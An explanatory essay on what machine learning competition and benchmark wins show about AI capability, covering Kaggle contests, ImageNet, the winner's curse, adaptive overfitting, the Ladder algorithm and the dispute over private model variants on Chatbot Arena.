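# What machine learning competition wins show about AI capability, and what they hide

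## How competitions work and what a win is taken to show

In a machine learning competition, teams build computer models for a set problem and fixed rules decide the ranking. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) defines a competition as a task with an objective scoring function, on which independent teams make parallel attempts within a limited period. Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so organisers need two collections of examples. Teams fit, or "train", their models on one. The other, the test set, is only for scoring, and no model should have been trained on it.

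Most people outside a machine learning competition care less about its specific problem than about what the result suggests about AI more broadly. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that chief executives now cite their models' scores on MMLU, a test of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, to shareholders. ARC Prize, whose 2026 contests in abstract reasoning carry $2 million in prizes, presents them as a way to speed up progress toward artificial general intelligence. Whether a competition win (here, first place or a medal-level result) supports such broad conclusions depends on how the contest works and on what one wants the winner to be good at.

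### Kaggle, ImageNet and the olympiads

In many competitions, entrants try to predict answers that the organizers keep hidden. The best-known host is Kaggle, a website that Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2017 (Bönisch and Losaria, *Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025). A company or research group supplies the data and the prize money, and almost anyone may enter. Entrants might predict how much share prices will fluctuate over the next ten minutes, or find blood vessels in a kidney scan. The contest closes after some months, and a single final ranking decides who won.

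Other contests have no closing date, and winning means holding the best score so far. These are benchmarks, tests that researchers share and keep reusing. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, became the standard benchmark for object recognition. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly challenge in which programs had to name the object in a photograph, choosing among 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers published labelled training images, released the test images without labels, and scored predictions on their own server. An answer counted as right if the correct category was among five guesses. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto made errors on 16.4% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A year later the vast majority of entries used the winner's method,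 deep convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of adjustable filters. The yearly challenges ended, but researchers went on comparing new methods on the same images.

Other contests are made for people. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets secondary-school students six problems over two days, and human graders read the written proofs. Roughly one contestant in twelve gets a gold medal, so an AI system "at gold level" has passed a threshold but may not have beaten everyone. AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, also runs contests on problems with no known perfect answer, such as scheduling and routing, where a program earns points for the quality of its solution. AI systems are often left out of the official ranking, and their developers run them on the same problems and compare their scores with the human results. The fairest comparisons hold the AI system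 to the same conditions as the humans. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports a system that outscored every contestant on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, the programming counterpart of the mathematics contest, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions.

### One Kaggle contest from data to prize

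In 2022 two projects that map the human body's tissues ran a Kaggle contest called Hacking the Human Body. *Segmenting functional tissue units across human organs* (Jain, Godwin and colleagues, 2023) is the organisers' full account. Competitors had to write a program that outlines functional tissue units in microscope images of five organs. A functional tissue unit is the smallest piece of tissue that performs a distinct function and repeats throughout an organ. Glomeruli, which filter blood in the kidney, are one example.

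The organisers gathered 880 images on which experts had outlined or checked the units. They released 351 of these, with the outlines, as training data. They kept 290 as the public test set and 239 as the private test set, and competitors could not download either. Teams trained their models themselves and then uploaded code, which Kaggle ran on the hidden images. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes the older Kaggle format, in which the platform released the whole test set without labels, with public and private examples shuffled together, and teams sent back predictions for all of it.

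Each entry received a Dice score, which is twice the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If both outlines cover 100 pixels and overlap on 80, the score is 0.8. A team could submit up to five times a day, and after each submission it saw its average Dice score on the public test set and its place on the leaderboard. Over three months, 1,175 teams made 39,568 submissions. At the end, each team picked at most two of its entries, and scores on the private test set determined the final ranking. The winning team made 264 submissions, scored 0.835 and received $15,000. Second and third place scored 0.833 and 0.832.

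Those margins are thin. When the organisers dropped each team's three worst images per organ, the third-placed team ranked first, although the original order held when they dropped one or five per organ. The organisers also acknowledged that the Dice score ignores whether two neighbouring units have merged into one, so a program can score well and still count the units wrongly. Another metric might have suited the problem better, but Kaggle recommended the familiar Dice score, partly because competitors were less likely to find loopholes in it.

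### Why the deciding scores stay hidden

A team learns a little about the hidden images from each public score. Suppose it tries a hundred changes to its model, none of which helps. Some will raise the public score by luck, and a team that keeps only those will climb the public leaderboard with a model that is no better. A team that makes five submissions a day for three months has more than 450 chances to do this. It can't do the same with the private test set, because teams see their private scores only after they have chosen their final entries. The limit of two final entries also matters, because a team free to enter all 264 of its versions could be ranked by whichever got the luckiest private score.

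Benchmarks without a private split have to limit submissions instead. ImageNet asks researchers to make no more than two submissions a week to its scoring server. But a notice from ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company, had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months.

A private test set may also be harder than the public one. Kaggle's *InClass Setup Guide*, written for teachers who run student contests, says that the platform assigns test rows to the two parts at random by default, so both scores estimate the same thing. Other organisers make the two parts differ on purpose. HeroX's *Optiver Realized Volatility Prediction* gives the rules of a $100,000 contest on share-price volatility, in which the final scoring used market data from the three months after the training period, which no model could have seen. In a contest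 described in *Vasculature segmentation in 3D hierarchical phase-contrast tomography images of human kidneys* (Jain, Walsh and colleagues, 2024), the public test kidney came from a donor whose other kidney was in the training data, while the private one came from a new donor and was imaged at a different X-ray beamline. The team that finished second scored 0.04 on the public test and 0.755 on the private one, and rose 1,022 places. The organisers call its solution overfitted to the private test set, which is odd because the team had no feedback from that set. The two scores show that the program worked under one set of conditions and failed under another.

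### Test loss and population loss

The distinction behind all this has a simple mathematical form. Let f be a model, x an example such as a photograph, and y the correct answer. A loss function L puts a number on each error; for a right-or-wrong task it is 0 when f(x) equals y and 1 otherwise. On a test set of n examples,

test loss = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

which is the average error on the examples at hand. The population loss is the average over everything that the same source of data, D, could produce:

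population loss = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn at random from D,

where E stands for the expected value. A model that mislabels 80 of 1,000 test photographs has a test loss of 0.08. Nobody can compute its population loss, because nobody has unlimited photographs, but the test loss is an estimate of it. Roelofs and colleagues, who set out both definitions, add the condition that makes the estimate trustworthy: the model must not depend on the test set. Teams that choose among models by their test scores break the condition, and the gap that can then open between the two losses is adaptive overfitting. Where a contest reports scores instead of losses, so that higher is better, the corresponding quantity is population performance.

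All of this assumes that the test examples and the later ones come from the same source D. That assumption fits photographs well enough, but it fits an olympiad poorly because a committee picks six problems and tries to make them unlike earlier ones. Sculley and colleagues argue that random draws from a fixed source are the wrong model for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code or images. In their view, people want such systems to succeed on problems unlike anything the systems have encountered before. A low loss on random draws from familiar material does not guarantee that they will.

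### What "capability" could mean

In its narrowest sense, capability is population performance, which means that the winning tissue program would do equally well on new slides that the same laboratories prepared in the same way. A hospital that uses other stains and microscopes would want a broader capability, which is skill at this kind of task wherever it comes up. General capability is broader still and covers many kinds of task, including ones the contest didn't test. Someone who infers from a system's olympiad proofs that it can also find faults in software or read a contract is assuming general capability.

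Paid work differs in kind from a competition. A client seldom supplies a scoring function, so whoever does the job has to work out what the problem is, cope with missing information and notice mistakes without a leaderboard to reveal them. A system with high scores on many tests may therefore still do a given job badly. A narrow model, however, can be worth a lot of money if its one source of data is valuable, as a volatility model is to a trading firm.

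The inference from a win to competence therefore has several steps. The system had the top score on a test set, so it has high population performance; so it is good at this kind of task under other conditions; so it has an ability that will show in other tasks; so it would do useful work. The contest itself establishes only the opening statement. The rest can fail in at least seven places:

- The top entry among thousands may owe its position partly to luck.
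- Repeated scoring on one test set lets teams improve their scores without improving their models.
- Examples that the system meets later may come from a different source, or from the same source after it has changed.
- If the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory.
- Systems that rank highest on one task may rank lower on another, even one that looks similar.
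- Behind the score there may be computing power, supporting software or human help that a later user will not have.
- A job may require things that the contest left out or that its scoring rule ignored.

### The case for trusting wins and the case against

Sculley and colleagues argue that competitions are the most rigorous evidence available about generative AI. They all did the work at Kaggle, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their argument does not depend on their authority. Modern language models train on much of the internet. Once a test has been put online or sent to a company's servers, it is safest to assume that later models have had access to it, so a published benchmark loses its value. A competition gives every team a new problem at the same time. It can keep the test data on isolated machines, or score entries on data that did not exist when the models were trained.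 Thousands of rivals look for flaws in the set-up. Entrants cannot choose the test after seeing the results, though a company can still choose which results to publicise.

Critics argue that a win mostly shows skill at the contest. Hardt, who credits benchmarks with driving much of the field's progress, summarises their case. Any measure tends to become less reliable when people compete on it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Models also exploit accidental patterns in the data. The resulting scores are misleading, especially when they compare machines with humans, and much fails to transfer outside the contest. Sculley and colleagues themselves report examples from a Kaggle contest to detect simulated alien signals in radio-telescope recordings. Competitors could work out the answers from the files' timestamps. The organisers had also computed the artificial signals at a lower numerical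 precision than the background, which left a trace that a model could learn. A program that relied on either clue would have scored well but been useless for detecting signals at a real telescope.

A competition score can reveal less about an AI system than about a human. An olympiad medal is evidence of a teenager's wider ability because teenagers who solve such problems tend to be good at much other mathematics, and no one has to check this for each medallist. A system trained on 22,000 selected contest problems, as Ginsburg's was, may have reached the same score in a different way, so those other abilities need to be tested.

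Some sceptics conclude that only performance in real deployments counts. Sculley and colleagues accept that testing in deployment is unavoidable in highly specialised fields, but reply that if every firm tested privately, on its own terms, the field would lose shared knowledge of why models succeed or fail. The strongest argument for competitions is that they produce trustworthy, comparable scores, but the critics mostly question what those scores measure. Sculley and colleagues claim less on that point than their title suggests, since they list the connection between competitions and real-world performance among the subjects that still need study.

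## Chance and selection at the top of a leaderboard

A test score estimates an entry's performance from a limited number of examples. If the organisers had drawn a different test set from the same source, every entry would have scored a little higher or lower. This luck roughly cancels out across a large field, but the winner is selected for having the highest score, and luck helps to produce high scores. A winner's score is therefore higher, on average, than its population performance. This effect is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to buy it.

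### How much luck the top score contains

Suppose a model labels 90% of photographs correctly in the long run and faces a test set of 10,000. Its score will vary from one such test set to another with a standard deviation, known as the standard error, of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003,

or 0.3 percentage points. Now suppose that 1,000 teams enter models that are all exactly this good, and that their errors are independent. If the errors follow a bell curve, the luckiest of the 1,000 can expect to land about 3.2 standard errors above its true level. The winner will therefore score about 91% with a model whose true accuracy is 90%, and the leaderboard will show a ranking from 1 to 1,000 of entries that don't differ at all.

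The advantage grows slowly with the size of the field:

| Equally good entries | Expected top score, in standard errors above the true level | In points, independent errors | In points, errors correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

The last column is usually more realistic. All entries are scored on the same photographs, and similar models make errors on the same ones. If the errors of any two entries correlate at 0.75, three quarters of the variance is shared by all entries. That part raises or lowers all scores together, so it doesn't affect who wins. The remaining quarter has a standard deviation half as large as before, because √0.25 = 0.5, so the luckiest entry gains about half a point instead of one.

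### Correcting a winner's score

In a real contest some entries are better than others, and the winner has earned part of its lead. Let t be the standard deviation of true quality across the field and s the standard error of each score. If quality and noise both follow bell curves and the noise is independent of quality, then

expected true score = field mean + t²/(t² + s²) × (observed score − field mean).

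The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that reflects quality. Statisticians call the correction shrinkage because it pulls each score towards the mean. Suppose a field has a mean of 90%, t = 0.4 points and s = 0.3 points. The fraction is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.64. Observed scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the best of 1,000 entries should score about 91.6%, and its expected true accuracy is 90 + 0.64 × 1.6, or about 91.0%. The winner is a good model, but about five entries in this field would have a true accuracy above 91.0%. The curse is worst where many entries are nearly tied. If t were 2 points instead, the fraction would be 0.98 and the correction would almost vanish.

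*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same relation for AI systems that generate several modified versions of themselves, test them and keep the best. It also covers the case where a version is kept only if it beats the current one. Suppose a change makes the system worse by an amount e, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e. The noise averages zero over all trials, but in the trials where the change passes, the measurement is on average about 1.5e too high, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about 0.5e. New benchmark records go through a similar filter, because few people hear about methods that fail to beat the old record.

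Shrinkage is already used for product experiments. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta (2026) found that the effects of changes chosen for launch were often overestimated, and they corrected the estimates by an amount that varies by experiment. Applying shrinkage to a leaderboard requires choosing a reference group, which is difficult. A Kaggle ranking includes beginners and abandoned attempts, and shrinking a strong team's score towards their average would be unfair. The mean and spread of the serious contenders make a better reference, though someone has to decide who those are.

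### Estimates for language models

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the winner's curse on 14 language-model benchmarks without assuming that chance variation in scores follows a bell curve. One benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks from GitHub repositories, with results for 173 systems. The researchers drew about 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked all the systems on that draw, and calculated how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. They did this 5,000 times, averaged the excess, and scaled it down because a smaller set of tasks is noisier. Since each draw uses the same tasks for every system, the method accounts for systems that tend to succeed and fail together.

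In the February 2026 rankings, two systems shared first place at 79.2%, and the correction took 0.9 points off each. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the correction. The joint leaders had 30.5% and 29.0% chances of coming first in a draw, and the third-placed system had a 26.4% chance. Results on the 500 tasks were not enough to rank the thirteen systems in the leading group reliably.

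A score of 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so among 13 equally good and independent systems, the winner's score would be about 3 points too high. The estimate of 0.9 points is much lower, probably because the systems tend to solve the same tasks and are not equally good. On other benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 points on one with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on an instruction-following test with 50 tasks. On that test, 19 of 81 models shared the leading group. Two of the 14 benchmarks had a single clear leader, so first place can be decisive.

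Xu and colleagues checked their method by picking the winner on one half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring it on the other half. The winner's first score was too high by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. Halving a test makes it noisier, so the 2.38-point figure overstates the problem on the full benchmarks. The correction also accounts only for luck in the draw of tasks, not for tuning to the test or contamination. Keeping a test secret helps with those two problems, but the winner's curse affects private tests just as much.

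### Shake-ups on Kaggle

Kaggle contestants see the effect of this luck when a contest ends and the private leaderboard replaces the public one. They call the change in rankings a shake-up and measure it as the average number of places teams move, divided by the number of teams.

A big shake-up, which people often take as a sign that teams overfitted to the public test set, can also happen by chance. If 1,000 teams were equally good and their luck on the two sets was independent, the private ranking would be random relative to the public one, and the average team would move 333 places. With the differences in quality from the worked example (t = 0.4, s = 0.3 on each set), the average move would still be about 190 places, even though no team had tuned anything to the public scores. For this reason, Roelofs and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks in their study of overfitting. When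 they did look at shake-ups, the results generally agreed with their own analysis about which contests had problems, so a shake-up is a reasonable prompt to investigate.

Some shake-ups have an identifiable cause. In the M5 Forecasting contest, teams predicted 28 days of sales at Walmart. Sales had risen from May to June in each of the five previous years, and many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor such as 1.02 or 1.05, which improved their public scores. Bönisch and Losaria report that when the June 2016 figures broke the pattern, some teams in the public top 100 plummeted, while others who had avoided the multiplier rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. The teams that used a multiplier had all made the same bet, so their bad luck was not independent.

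Bönisch and Losaria estimate that, across Kaggle's history, a team's public and private scores differ on average by 5–10% of the range of public scores. Because that range includes the weakest entries, this difference may be much larger than the gaps between the leading teams.

### Medical imaging contests

Labelled medical scans are scarce and expensive, so medical imaging contests often have small test sets. In the RSNA-MICCAI brain tumour contest, teams used MRI scans to predict whether a glioblastoma, a type of brain tumour, had a particular chemical modification to its DNA. About 310 samples were available. According to Bönisch and Losaria, the scores used to rank teams were nearly indistinguishable from those of random submissions, and the gap between public and private scores was unusually large. If a program guesses yes or no at random on 310 evenly balanced cases, its accuracy has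 a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, and the best of 1,000 such programs would be expected to get about 59% right.

Entries in Hacking the Human Body learned to find tissue units, but the winner's average Dice score on the 239 private images was only 0.002 higher than the runner-up's. That lead would exceed two standard errors only if the difference between the two programs' scores had a standard deviation across images of less than about 0.015. The programs would have to score almost the same on every image, and they probably did not, since leaving out a few of each team's worst images was enough to change the winner.

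Counting images also overstates the evidence, because images from the same patient resemble one another. The private test data in the kidney-vessel contest came from one new donor. However many slices the scan contains, it is a sample of one for predicting how a program will do on the next patient. A hospital choosing between the top few programs in such a contest would do better to treat them as tied and compare them on its own scans.

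### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Kaggle, everyone can at least see how many teams entered. But when a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result, outsiders don't know how many it tested, so they can't correct for the selection.

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 and now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a positive strength π and sets the probability that model i beats model j at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%. Every major lab uses the leaderboard, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation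 service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They sampled live comparisons between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs. A provider could see each variant's score, release the one it liked and leave the other scores unpublished.

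To estimate how much testing more variants helps, the researchers first ran a simulation, in which the best score rose with the number of variants. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, so neither figure deserves much weight. Their live experiment is more informative. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

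The margins of error on the identical pair were around 20 points each way, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. A provider can still gain from that noise by testing several variants and picking the best. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 21 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues also argued that private testing gives large providers more of the site's data to learn from. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. They trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. The copies' win rate against a fixed opponent on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Their scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell slightly, which suggests the gain was specific to Arena-style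 prompts.

### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected several of these claims. LMArena pointed out that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve, and that the width the researchers chose for the curve determined the result. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. LMArena said that any provider could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. It also objected that an AI judge, not human voters, decides the results on ArenaHard.

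The two sides disagree less about the size of the effect than they seem to. The best of 50 identical variants should score 2.25 standard errors too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points, roughly half of what the Cohere experiment suggests. More votes per variant would explain the difference, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. By the same rule, the operators' 11-point gain would be about 19 points if each variant had only 1,000 votes. A gain of 10 to 20 points from luck can move a model past several close rivals, but it can't turn a weak model into a leading one.

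They disagree more deeply about variants that really differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on the simulation, separates luck in the votes from true differences between versions. It defends selecting for true differences because helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a fair point about users of the released model, who get the better version, but selection still distorts the comparison between companies. Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation that a provider with a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one if only the weaker provider can choose among many variants. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the operators' first public response skipped this point, and that unpublished scores hide how well vendors are really doing.

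Selection by votes also favours whatever voters like, which may not be what other users need. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard that it had customised to appeal to voters. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the downloadable version to the site to be scored separately (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Both sides have a point about whether the practice was secret. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, published a policy that allowed anonymous tests of unreleased models, with results going privately to the provider. But in their reply, the operators promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that providers may test several variants, which implies that the old one did not.

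### What Arena changed

The operators promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, they would mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule, introduced on 18 September 2025, which gives any model tested anonymously before release a "preliminary" tag until enough new votes arrive. Fresh votes are the right remedy for luck because they weren't used to select the model. If the old votes stay in the calculation, though, the new ones reduce the inflation without removing it. After 2,000 votes before release and 2,000 after it, about half of the original inflation remains.

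Arena now shows a rank spread next to each model's rank. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie wholly above the model's own. The worst rank is the number of models, including the model itself, whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own. Readers can see when the leader is effectively tied with others, but the scores are unchanged and still not corrected for the winner's curse.

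Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, and setting a public limit on variants, for example three at a time. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, contains neither measure. Providers may test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints", and Arena gives them the results privately. Readers still cannot tell whether a new top score was the company's only attempt or the best of thirty.

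## Repeated use of the same test set

The winner's curse would occur even if every team submitted one entry and never saw a score. But teams see their scores and use them to decide what to try next. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes how public scores can then keep improving while true performance does not. In theory, this adaptive overfitting can be far worse than the winner's curse. Most attempts to measure it have found little, and researchers have spent a decade working out why.

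### Fixed and adaptive choices

Suppose a team settles on k models before it sees any score on a test set of n examples. If the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, the probability that any of the k test losses differs from its population loss by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k) / (2n)). With 10,000 examples, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.2 points for 400 and 2.7 points for 40,000. Going from 400 models to 40,000 adds only half a point because the margin grows roughly with the square root of log k.

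The derivation adds up the chances of a misleading score for k models that someone could have listed in advance. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains that this fails when a team chooses each model after seeing earlier scores. The list would then have to include every model the team might have submitted under any sequence of scores, which can be an enormous number. In the worst case, the error grows like √(k/n). For 400 models and 10,000 examples, √(k/n) is 0.2, about eight times as large as √(log k / n), though both expressions leave out constant factors.

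### A rising score from coin flips

Blum and Hardt show that the worst case can happen by describing an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. Suppose the public test set consists of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. An attacker could proceed like this:

1. Answer every question by flipping a coin, submit the answers and note the score. Repeat until there are 400 sets of answers.
2. If a set scored below 50%, reverse all its answers, so that a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%.
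3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the 400 sets now give.

The score of a set of coin flips has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so after the reversals the sets score 50.4% on average. On any one question, the expected number of correct votes is therefore 201.6 out of 400. The standard deviation is 10 votes, which makes the majority right about 56% of the time. On new questions the majority vote is another coin flip, and its accuracy is 50%. (In Blum and Hardt's own version, the attacker discards the low-scoring sets instead of reversing them, which would bring the public score to about 54.5%.)

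| Sets of coin flips | Public score of the best single set | Public score of the majority vote | Accuracy of the majority vote on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53% | 50% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 79% | 50% |

The scores of the best single set show the effect of the winner's curse alone. The majority vote does better because it combines information from all the scores, while picking the best set uses very little of it.

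Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which offers no protection against the attack. Rounding starts to interfere only when the rounding error reaches about 1/√n, where n is the number of test questions. With 10,000 questions, that is one percentage point, which is often more than the gap between leading teams.

Many teams build ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. A team that picks the members of its ensemble by their public scores uses much the same procedure as the coin-flip example, but starts with better predictions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists other ordinary steps that create the same dependence on the test set, including choosing input variables, tuning a model's settings and deciding when to stop training.

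### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to give teams less feedback. The organiser chooses a step size η, for example 1 percentage point, and stores one number for each team, which is the lowest error rate that the team has been allowed to see. For each new submission, the organiser's software does the following:

1. It computes the submission's error rate on the public test set.
2. If this is lower than the stored number by more than η, it rounds the new error rate to the nearest multiple of η, shows it to the team and stores it.
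3. Otherwise it shows the old number again.

Suppose a team's first entry has an error rate of 23.7%, so the team sees 24%. Its second entry has an error rate of 23.3%. This is less than a point below 24%, so the team sees 24% again and can't tell whether its change helped. A third entry, at 22.1%, gets a new score of 22%.

The proof that this works counts how much a team could possibly learn. An error rate can fall by η only about 1/η times, so all the feedback amounts to a short record of which submissions were improvements and what they scored. There are a limited number of such records, and therefore a limited number of models that the team could have submitted in response. The bound for models fixed in advance then covers all of them at once. With a suitable step size, the number on the leaderboard stays, with high probability, within a constant multiple of

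(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the lowest population error among the team's entries so far. This holds for any strategy the team might use, and the error grows with a power of log k instead of √k.

The guarantee is weak for contests of ordinary size. With 400 submissions and 10,000 examples, the theorem's formula allows an error of about 16 points at 95% confidence, even with the best step size. The coin-flip attack gains less than that. The guarantee is more useful when there are many more submissions. A million submissions would raise the allowed error to only about 19 points, whereas a million sets of coin flips would produce a perfect public score.

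In simulations, the Ladder does much better than the theorem guarantees. Blum and Hardt tested a version that needs no preset step size, because it shows a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error. On 4,000 public labels, an attack they adapted to this version gained no more than the luckiest of the random guesses would have. The restriction also did little harm to honest teams. When the researchers replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

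A team with several accounts can get around the Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed to keep the Ladder accurate grows in proportion to the participant's number of accounts. The organisers would have needed 30 times as much data for the same guarantee against a team like Baidu's, which used 30 accounts on ImageNet's server.

The Ladder also does not score every entry. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) cites a proof that, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, no efficient algorithm with n examples can give even roughly valid answers to more than about n² adaptively chosen queries. The Ladder avoids this limit by tracking only a team's best result.

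Dwork and colleagues designed a more general tool, the reusable holdout, for checking many findings against one hidden dataset. The analyst computes a quantity on the training data, such as a model's accuracy, and an algorithm called Thresholdout compares it with the same quantity on the hidden data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If the model has overfitted, the analyst gets the hidden-data value with random noise added. The noise limits how much any single hidden example can affect the answers, a property called differential privacy. Thresholdout can answer a number of queries exponential in n, the number of hidden examples, provided that the analyst overfits no more than about n² times.

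### Public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests

Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests to find out how much real teams overfit. They chose classification contests, in which entries assign examples to categories, with at least 1,000 submissions each. They estimated how far a model had adapted to the public examples by subtracting its public loss from its private loss.

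For the contests scored by accuracy, they first compared public and private scores across all submissions, looking for a general drift between the two. They then repeated the comparison for the top 10% by public score, because those entries had probably adapted the most. Finally, they calculated how likely the observed gaps would be if only chance separated the two scores.

Public and private scores agreed closely in most contests. The results were more mixed among the top entries, but any overfitting was typically worth less than one percentage point of accuracy. One of the most heavily used contests, on predicting voting outcomes, was not an outlier, even though it received 35,247 submissions on a public test set of 696 examples. With that many submissions on a yes-or-no task of that size, a single attacker could reach a perfect public score using random guesses.

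Most of the outliers had an identifiable problem. In a contest on decoding brain recordings, the organisers divided the seven test subjects between the public and private sets instead of shuffling their recordings together, so a model could suit the people in one set better than those in the other. A contest on the sentiment of reviews had 400 public and 100 private examples, and another contest had 209 of each. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the difference between scores on 400 and 100 examples has a standard error of 4.5 points, so a large gap can arise without any adaptation.

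Roelofs and colleagues concluded that differences between data sources may be a more pressing problem than reuse, and they questioned whether limits on reuse make results more reliable. Their doubt about limits goes further than their evidence. Kaggle restricted how often teams could submit, so these contests can't show what would have happened without a limit. Kaggle teams also know that the private set decides the prize, which gives them a reason not to chase public scores, whereas researchers competing on a benchmark without a private set have an incentive to chase them.

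The contests also lasted months, while researchers may use a benchmark for many years. Judging by their names, at least ten of the 34 contests scored by accuracy were university coursework, where there is probably less pressure to gain the last fraction of a point. Regression contests, in which entries predict quantities such as prices, were left for future work. Even an effect smaller than one point can decide a contest as close as Hacking the Human Body.

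### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Researchers often tune on the test set, even though this breaks a textbook rule. When a benchmark's organisers withhold the test labels, researchers frequently use the labelled validation set both for tuning, its intended purpose, and for reporting results. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, found this practice in the published code of several well-known image and language models and measured its effect on scores.

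Their experiment concerned hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. They used eight model designs for each of five datasets, with 30 runs per design. In each run they split the data afresh, drew 30 random combinations of settings and trained a model with each, for a total of 36,000 models. They then compared the test score of the model that did best on the validation set with the highest test score in that run.

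Tuning on the test set raised the average score of every design. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the gain was between 0.08 and 0.18 points. The gain was larger on the smaller language datasets, reaching 2.8 points for one model on RTE, a dataset of about 2,800 examples for judging whether one sentence follows from another. When the researchers rescored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on an independent set of 2,000 similar images, the advantage could no longer be distinguished from noise.

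The rankings barely changed when all eight designs were tuned on the test set. The order stayed the same on three datasets, and on each of the other two, one pair of nearly tied neighbours swapped places. But when only one design was tuned on the test set and its rivals were tuned properly, that design moved up in 18 of the 40 cases. A leaderboard may therefore rank entries reliably even when every score on it is too high, but a new method that beats older ones by a point may owe its lead to being tuned on the test set.

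This is weaker evidence about adaptive overfitting than one might expect from the number of models. Fregonara and colleagues drew the settings at random, so no model depended on an earlier score. They measured the benefit of picking the best of 30, which is close to the winner's curse. They acknowledge that a search that learns from earlier results, or a person tuning by hand, could produce larger gaps.

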